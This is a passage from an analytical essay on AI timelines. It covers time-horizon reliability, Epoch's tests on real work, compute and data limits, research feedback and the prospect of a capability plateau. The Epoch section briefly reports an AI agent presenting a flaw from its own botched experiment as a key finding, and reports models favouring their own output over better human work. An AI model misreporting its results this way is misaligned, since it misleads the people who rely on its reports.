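METR's paired results show that the model is too optimistic about reliability. It predicts that an agent's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data that Ord analysed, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. The forum post *tdko's shortform* gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a ratio of 5.5. In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. On the day it added that agent, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests that the agent's 50% horizon was in that range.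 If so, the ratio was at least 5.2.

Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

This is the constant-rate model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but more failure on short ones, so high reliability is further away than Ord first thought. The table shows how many times longer the 50% horizon is than the horizon at a stricter standard, and how long it takes to close that gap if horizons double every four months.

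| Success rate | Gap at a constant rate | Wait | Gap with k = 0.6 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times | 7 months | 6.6 times | 11 months |
| 99% | 69 times | 2.0 years | 1,160 times | 3.4 years |
| 99.9% | 693 times | 3.1 years | 54,000 times | 5.2 years |

Nobody knows which curve to trust at success rates this high. METR fits a third curve, which matches the data slightly better than Hamilton's but makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But because horizons grow exponentially, the two curves differ by only about a year and a half of growth, or just over four doublings.

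A month-long project, for example, takes a skilled person about 167 working hours. If AI's 50% horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in May 2026, AI would reach 99% reliability on such projects in mid-2029 under the constant-rate model and in late 2030 with k at 0.6. With seven-month doublings and k at 0.6, it would do so in 2034.

So unreliability alone delays AI by years rather than decades, unless the trend slows. Even a small slowdown could stretch the delay to decades. With k at 0.6, the month-long project is between 13 and 14 doublings away. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 25% longer than the one before, they would take about 26 years altogether.

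### Whether failures are random slips

METR's data suggest that much of what looks like unreliability is a stable difference between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, whereas the arithmetic treats every failure as bad luck at some step. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each task were around one half, six attempts at the same task would almost never all end the same way.

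*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) undermines Hamilton's finding that agents fail less as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were unchanged. Longer lists in the prompt explained the largest part of the drop. An AI that performs a step correctly 99% of the time in isolation may therefore do worse on that step as part of a longer task.

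*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency directly. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

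That is still much better than if the errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. Instead, the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, so asking again would not help. Asking a different model might not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed one question about spatial relationships, although most of them could answer its three variants.

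The test overstates how often AI fails at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. AI doesn't need to be perfectly reliable to match skilled people, but people's mistakes are easier to tolerate if a colleague is likely to notice them.

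### Abilities that people take for granted

If AI consistently fails at certain tasks, it may lack an ability that those tasks require. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. The usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People aren't very good at reasoning, so machines can overtake them there first.

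Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern. Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Their human raters were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and following rules, while the order was reversed for the models. More computation barely helped with images. With less reasoning, the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 on vision.

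Perception is improving. The consistency score on vision rose from 31% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 74% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These gains came within one or a few versions, so whatever limits AI vision does not look like a fixed barrier.

In April 2025, Erdil used Moravec's paradox as part of his case for long timelines. He pointed out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents do. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it takes over work that evolution better prepared people to do. The last tasks would then be slow and expensive to automate even once AI could do them. He also expects research to be about as hard to automate as other remote work, because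 real workplaces involve many details that a list of coding tasks leaves out.

Erdil based his 20-year median on revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil thought a slowdown more likely, because very fast growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly. He assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling, which gave him roughly two decades. He still put a 30% chance on full automation of remote work within ten years.

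The slowdown hasn't shown up in the leading AI companies' revenue. Erdil put the industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and 15 months later OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion. That weakens his reason for going from eight years to 20, although one more year of fast growth doesn't rule out a slowdown in the following seven.

Learning on the job is another ability that people rarely notice they have. After a year, an employee knows which client needs a phone call and why the last redesign failed. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, then works from its instructions, its notes and whatever files it can search. METR's time horizons barely measure this ability. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace a day of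 an experienced employee's work.

Better notes and longer prompts may be enough for AI to learn on the job. Also, only one instance would have to learn each lesson, since a company can copy it to all the others. Neither point shows that current models can learn this way. To find out, someone would have to leave an AI in the same job for months and see whether it needed less correction over time, and no benchmark described here measures that.

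### Judgement on real work

Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, has tested some of these abilities on its own staff's tasks, which include designing graphics and planning research. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand his job to AI, which failed at every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger attempt that October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded AI's work by the same criteria as an employee's, and the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

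In both failures, the AI had the technical skill for the job but lacked the judgement to notice that something was wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to follow.

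Hong (2026) published the next round on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This gap is good evidence that benchmarks miss something that matters at work. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

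Epoch also tested whether AI agents could produce original research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. This is an early result based on a single technique, and most human researchers might also fail to match a given published idea.

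These results come from one small organisation that chose the tasks and graded the answers, so they are thin evidence about the whole economy. The criteria that AI still misses may also be the hardest, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that AI is 82% of the way there. On the other hand, Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

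### When one step still needs a person

Work that is 82% acceptable still needs a person to find and fix the other 18%. The cost of such leftovers follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s to show how much extra processors can speed up a program. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

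1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten days and AI can do nine days' worth of it instantly. The remaining work still takes a day, so automating 90% of the work makes the project at most ten times faster. If AI does its share ten times faster instead of instantly, the project becomes only 5.3 times faster.

The same formula shows roughly what Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder requires. A 2x speed-up is possible once AI does half the work, but 20x requires AI to do at least 95% of it. Each further doubling requires halving the share of work that people still do, which will tend to be the work that is hardest to automate. If each halving took longer than the one before, AI could stay close to full automation for many years without reaching it.

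The law assumes that the job stays the same, but in practice people would reorganise it. A company might drop the step that needs a person, or take on more of the projects where that step is small. A tenfold speed-up would also more than meet the standard of doubling the rate of technological progress if it applied to research in general. Weak links are a good reason to expect that some jobs will need people for a long time, but AI could still have large effects before the last weak link is gone.

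### The example of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the usual precedent for a slow last stretch. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Google's project, later renamed Waymo, began offering the public rides without safety drivers in part of Phoenix in 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. Driverless services still cover only certain areas.

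By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that, in the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. But California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. Its cars were much safer than people on average, but they still misread unusual situations that most human drivers would understand.

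Driverless cars show that a convincing demonstration can come many years before a dependable service, and that rare situations can cause trouble even after average performance is excellent. They are less useful for estimating how long other work will take. A car can't undo a crash, whereas an AI that writes a contract or a program can check and revise its draft before anyone relies on it. Regulators also have to approve driverless cars place by place, and each car needs expensive hardware. Progress is likely to be similarly slow on tasks where errors are severe and irreversible, such as surgery, but most office work has more room for correction.

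### Abilities that arrived early

The main argument against a long last stretch is that AI has repeatedly gone on to do what people had identified as the hard part. For example, AI solved the famous mathematics problem decades ahead of researchers' median forecast. Another example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that players must work out without instructions, designed to test how well AI learns something new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

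The software company MindStudio reported that the ARC Prize team, which runs the puzzles, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence. The same model met only 65% of Epoch's criteria, which supports the caution. A perfect score on a test designed to measure an ability that AI models lacked may therefore not show that they now have it.

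Time horizons are harder to dismiss, because METR has measured them in broadly the same way for years. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days in a January update, but growth has been faster recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling in less than four months. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of computing spending. METR's November findings about Anthropic are evidence against that slowdown.

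The 80% horizons have grown just as fast, which matters more for this argument. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August 2025, whereas the accelerating trend in *AI 2027* implied four hours by the end of that year. tdko saw this as strong evidence against the trend. The trend was too fast, but METR reported more than three hours in May 2026, seven times as long as GPT-5's horizon. In these figures, reliability has so far improved along with ability.

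The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks, which matter most for the last stretch. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The best models' abilities now exceed what the tests can measure, so a slowdown on jobs that take weeks could begin without appearing in the published trend.

### Results that would favour each side

Both sides can explain the present results, so they need to predict future ones. The table lists possible tests, with illustrative dates and thresholds.

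| Measure | Would favour a long last stretch | Would favour a short one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | The doubling time lengthens for two years running | It keeps doubling every four months until it passes a month of work |
| Remote Labor Index | The best score is still below 50% at the end of 2028 | The best score passes 90% on newly commissioned projects |
| Epoch's real work | Benchmark scores rise, but AI still misses the employee standard at the end of 2028 | AI meets the standard on most tasks, including new ones |
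| Easy questions about images | Consistency on vision stops improving | Models do as well on vision as on mathematics |
| Learning on the job | AI needs as much correction in its sixth month as in its first | It needs less each month, as a new employee would |

New tests built from AI's failures will start with low scores however capable AI becomes, because designers discard tasks that models can already do. A low first score is therefore weak evidence of a long last stretch. The time AI takes to master each new test is more informative. If that time keeps shrinking, even for work that people have to grade by hand, it will be hard to argue that the remaining tasks are of a different kind. If AI masters tests that can be graded automatically within months, but its scores on real work stay below the employee standard for years, the argument for a hard last stretch will have correctly predicted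 something that simple extrapolation of benchmarks did not.

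## What a plateau is and what could cause one

A plateau is a long period in which the best AI systems fall short of AGI and gain little in general capability, though their use may spread and their costs may fall. One could last for years if the tasks AI still can't do are hard enough.

The definition needs numbers to be checkable. One could draw up a long, fixed list of kinds of work, from drafting contracts to scheduling a hospital's nurses, and count the share that the best system can do to a skilled person's standard nine times out of ten. A plateau would then be a period of at least five years in which that share rises by less than one percentage point a year. These thresholds are illustrative. Nobody keeps such a list, although the Remote Labor Index covers a small part of one.

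### Hard cases

If the price of AI falls tenfold over a decade but AI masters no new kind of work, the decade is a plateau, even if it feels like rapid progress because many more people can afford AI. The decade is harder to classify if lower prices let AI do new things. Suppose an agent solves an engineering problem on 30% of its attempts, and a company that could once afford one attempt can now buy ten. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten will succeed about 97% of the time. If a program can also pick out a successful attempt, AI can do a new kind of work dependably, so the decade would include some real progress.

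Better reliability also counts as progress. If AI goes from completing most kinds of office tasks 80% of the time to 99% of the time, it has come much closer to automating them, even if it hasn't attempted any new ones.

If AI learned to prove any theorem that people can prove but improved at nothing else, that would still be a plateau, because mathematics is only one item on the list. Erdil gave a good reason for this view on an Epoch AI podcast, arguing that mathematics is one of probably hundreds of bottlenecks to technological progress, so automating it alone would not produce a flood of new technology.

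If a company kept its best systems to itself, outsiders could see a plateau where there was none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Several other situations are easy to mistake for a plateau. If time horizons doubled every two years instead of every four months, they would still grow 32-fold in a decade, from 16 hours to about three months of full-time work. Such slow growth could delay AGI by decades without any plateau. Benchmark scores can also level off because they are near the maximum. AI scores 94% on FrontierMath, so its score can rise by at most six more points however much better it gets at mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are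 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. When businesses adopt AI slowly, offices stay unchanged while AI improves, and a legal pause stops developers from building what they otherwise could.

### Chips and training runs

AI companies have improved their models partly by using more computing power, so a shortage of chips is the most obvious possible cause of a plateau. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, which means it now doubles about half as often. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief* some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant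 and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Raw computing power also understates what the new chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. They can't do this forever. Suppose a company owns a tenth of the total and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share doubles every year, so it would own all of the world's AI compute in a little over three years. After that, it could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch doubts that production can easily speed up to compensate, because annual capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

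Training runs also cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends companies will reach that length around 2027. To compensate, they could use more chips at once, if they can get them.

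The largest training runs may already be growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. So the record nearly doubled in 14 months, whereas the earlier trend would have raised it more than sixfold. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest, so larger runs may be missing. If the slowdown is real, AI capabilities accelerated despite it.

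### Electricity

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, and companies can't always get permits, turbines and grid connections as fast as they can buy chips. A power shortage would probably slow the growth of compute rather than stop it. Suppose new chips do 1.4 times as much computation per unit of energy each year. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, power would then have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, or 18-fold over five years. With no additional power, compute could still grow 1.4-fold a year as companies replaced old chips.

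### Data and reinforcement learning

Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pre-training, and the supply of good text is limited. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Epoch AI estimates that the stock is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, but progress has not slowed, partly because companies have found another way to train models.

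The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts at tasks supply much of the data. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies shifted their compute towards it because, for a time, it gave gains comparable to those from larger pre-training runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. The results show up in several measures. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In another analysis, it found that models trained to reason step by step had a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

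Reinforcement learning may be a second easy gain that will run out. It started with a very small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, is a fiftyfold increase that no company can repeat. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported on an Epoch AI analysis of these limits in 2025. Progress has sped up since then, so either the limit is still ahead or something else has made up for it. The data problem could also return in a different form, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts.

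### New ideas

Researchers also improve AI by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. Cotra notes that each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Companies have so far made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute, but progress would slow if research effort stopped growing.

A plateau could also come from the lack of a major new idea. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic document, notes that advances as large as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Anthropic argued that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind its model Claude now handles well, but conceded that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could take AI further than that. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared how Claude and human researchers chose the next step in research sessions.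 The best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic considers a stall the least likely of three scenarios for AI research. It has a commercial interest in being right, but the improvement in research judgement is some evidence for its view.

Investors could also withdraw their money, which would slow several of these inputs at once.

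### How slower inputs could lead to decades

Any of these causes could delay AGI without stopping progress completely. One way to see this is through effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that needs only a third as much compute for the same result triples effective compute.

Suppose AGI needs a millionfold increase in effective compute. If hardware improves 2.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 7.5x a year and the increase takes about 7 years. If hardware improves only 1.2x a year and algorithms 1.3x, it takes about 31 years. The table shows how long it takes if only one input slows, and for different sizes of the required increase. All the inputs are illustrative, although 2.5x matches the recent growth in chips sold.

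| Hardware, per year | Algorithms, per year | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 3x | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 1.2x | 3x | 5 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 2.5x | 1.3x | 6 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 1.2x | 1.3x | 16 years | 31 years | 47 years |

For a millionfold increase, a severe slowdown in one input adds only four or five years. A wait of decades requires both to slow.

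A gradual slowdown can have a surprisingly large effect. If growth again starts at 7.5x a year, which is about 2.9 doublings, and each year brings 10% fewer doublings than the year before, the millionfold increase takes about 11 years. If each year brings 14% fewer, it takes 21 years. At 15% fewer it never happens, because all the future doublings add up to slightly less than a millionfold. So two forecasters who agree about the present and disagree only slightly about the slowdown could give dates decades apart.

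The millionfold figure is arbitrary. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, or whether any amount would be enough with current methods. Erdil doubts that effective compute is well defined, because many important algorithms work only at large scale, so they don't multiply performance equally at every size.

Erdil offers a less arbitrary target, the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it. He expects AI to need about as much computing power as all human brains combined before its work matters more to the economy than human work. His rough estimates imply about 10²⁵ operations a second for the brains, 2,500 times the 4 × 10²¹ for all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. If computing power grew 2.5x a year, it would close that gap around 2033. At 1.2x a year, it would take until around 2067. But an estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong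 by a factor of ten or more, and AI might need much less than a brain does for the same work.

A compute shortage would also delay better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. They then apply the model to OpenAI's projection of its own compute, in which growth slows. In the model, AI completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

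### Research feedback

Anthropic's progress accelerated in 2026 without a matching acceleration in training compute, which does not fit that model well. The most likely explanation is research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This feedback is the best argument against a plateau, because it could supply more research effort as ideas become harder to find.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubled pace, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its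 estimate falls from about 2x to 1.4x if it includes models from other companies, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra calculates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than 2x. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one part of effective compute. For the total to grow twice as fast while hardware growth stays the same, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (These are the figures one gets if algorithms had supplied between two-thirds and half of the earlier growth.) Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the measurements are uncertain.
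2. Researchers' work is only one input to better algorithms. If experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's figure must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which Cotra thinks lines up surprisingly well. But her conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate. If she started from 1.4x instead of 2x, the first two steps would imply that labour is only about three times as productive.

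Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. In the model he uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and experiment compute makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, whereas METR estimates about 80%. His argument is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiment compute is a separate quantity. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would weaken research feedback considerably.

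In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once.

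OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Although the overall completion rate doubled in seven months, by Amdahl's law the tasks that agents still fail will limit the overall gain. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of activity, such as code written and experiments run.

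### Whether software can improve without more chips

The evidence from 2026 does not settle what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both adding chips throughout. In the effective-compute example, if algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast as in the 3x case, they would multiply effective compute by about 15.6 a year. Hardware growth could then fall to 1.2x a year, and the millionfold increase would still take less than five years. But if algorithms can't keep improving at that pace without more hardware, the slower rows of the table apply.

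The AI Futures Project thinks that software improvements alone could create a powerful feedback loop. In its model, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI, even if the number of chips grows only slowly. Its August update lowered the estimated probability of very fast acceleration by accounting for the time needed to train a new AI before a better algorithm has any effect.

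Erdil thinks such a process would probably run out, because he expects shortages of data and experimental compute to limit it if research effort grows by many orders of magnitude. He admits his arguments are not very strong. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. He expects AI to feed back into its own progress eventually, but through the whole economy. AI would first have to automate much of ordinary work, and the extra output would then pay for more chips and produce more data.

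Tadepalli's formula helps show where they disagree. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. An algorithm that doubles efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, which makes research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Progress then accelerates if the next doubling is less than 1.46 times as hard to find as the last, and slows if it is harder than that, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. If compute doubles along with labour, ideas can become up to twice as hard to find before progress slows.

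Nobody has measured either number well. The formula also assumes that more labour can always partly replace missing compute, which Erdil doubts. Whitfill and colleagues can't settle the question because their model rules out self-sustaining software progress by assumption. In a November 2025 article included in Epoch AI's research guide, *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider the data behind the whole debate less reliable than most people realise and call for experiments. For instance, a company could give some researchers the best AI but a fixed amount of compute for a year, and compare their progress with that of colleagues whose compute kept growing.

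Research feedback has made a plateau in the next year or two much less likely than it seemed in 2025. It is weaker evidence against a plateau in the 2030s, when the leading companies may no longer be able to expand faster than the world's chip production.

### The AI winters

AI has stalled before, in periods called AI winters. Early programs solved small puzzles by searching through possible moves, but the number of possibilities grew rapidly as problems became more realistic. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government then cut most of its support for AI research. The US military's research agency also reduced its spending in the mid-1970s.

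Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had written down. These programs were expensive to update and failed on cases that no rule covered. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and good enough. Companies and governments cut their funding again.

In both winters, research stalled and funders lost patience, and each problem made the other worse. Computers kept getting faster throughout. That part of the comparison still applies, since better hardware does not prevent a plateau if nobody has a method that can use it.

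The comparison fails partly because AI now has many paying customers. Governments funded most early research for what it might one day produce, and few businesses depended on the results. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 for which it has data. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A plateau that began in 2027 would therefore leave a large industry selling useful products, and some of the income could fund the search for a new method. Today's methods have also kept improving with more compute for well over a decade, unlike those of the 1970s and 1980s.

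### Telling a plateau from a pause

A few months without progress are weak evidence of a plateau. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's Capabilities Index in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. The uncertainty range for the Gemini score is about 7 points wide, or roughly four months of progress at that rate. Short pauses are also normal while companies wait for new chips or train their next model.

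The clearest sign of a plateau would be a large increase in inputs with little improvement. If several companies trained models with ten times as much compute as before and each gained only a point or two, the wait for the next model would no longer be a good explanation for flat scores, as it would be if new data centres were late. Annual figures on chip sales and training compute would help outsiders distinguish the two cases, but companies would have to disclose more about their training runs than they do now.

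Research activity could give an earlier warning. Fortune reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026. If that number kept rising for two years while capabilities stayed flat, ideas would probably be the bottleneck. If experiments fell along with capabilities, a shortage of chips or money would be the more likely cause.

Outside evaluators would also need to see companies' performance data for unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic, because a company might hold back its best model for safety or commercial reasons. They would need to include work graded by hand as well, because a benchmark on which every model scores 98% cannot show further progress. A plateau would be hard to deny if models still scored well below the maximum on new tests, the best unreleased models were no better than the public ones, and both conditions had held through two generations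 of chips.

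## What useful but non-transformative AI does to output and jobs

Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, its effects would keep growing for many years. Companies are still working out how to use the models they can already buy, and prices could continue to fall. Suppose the best AI in 2046 is about as capable as it was in late 2026. It proves hard theorems, writes most routine software and finishes many research tasks that take a person a few hours, but people still have to check its work and do whatever it can't. Twenty years would be long enough for hospitals, courts and building firms to reorganise around it. If AI improved slowly instead of stopping, they would also have new abilities to adapt to each year.

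Small changes in growth add up over decades. After twenty years, an economy that grows 2.5% a year is about 10% larger than if it had grown 2% a year.

### Where useful ends and transformative begins

By one test, AI is transformative if it doubles the rate of technological progress. Economists usually measure that rate, roughly, by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts recent US TFP growth at about 1% a year, so AI would pass the test if it raised that to about 2% and kept it there.

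Electricity is hard to classify as transformative or not. It lit cities, made lifts and refrigerators practical and reorganised factory work, so it changed civilisation by any ordinary standard. But it did not permanently double the growth rate of US output per person, which has averaged roughly 2% a year since the late 19th century.

The internet falls short more clearly. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that most knowledge work now depends on the internet, which would have sounded crazy in its early days, yet the effect on productivity has been small. According to Karger and colleagues, the computing boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth, but the boost soon faded.

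One weakness of the numerical test is that it depends on the starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that US TFP grew by around 2% a year after the Second World War. AI could therefore double today's rate just by returning growth to its postwar level. The test still gives a workable boundary. Useful but non-transformative AI changes how most people work, as the internet did, without doubling the rate of technological progress for more than a few years.

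### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the view that AI's effects will take decades. They set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will spread at the pace of earlier tools. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

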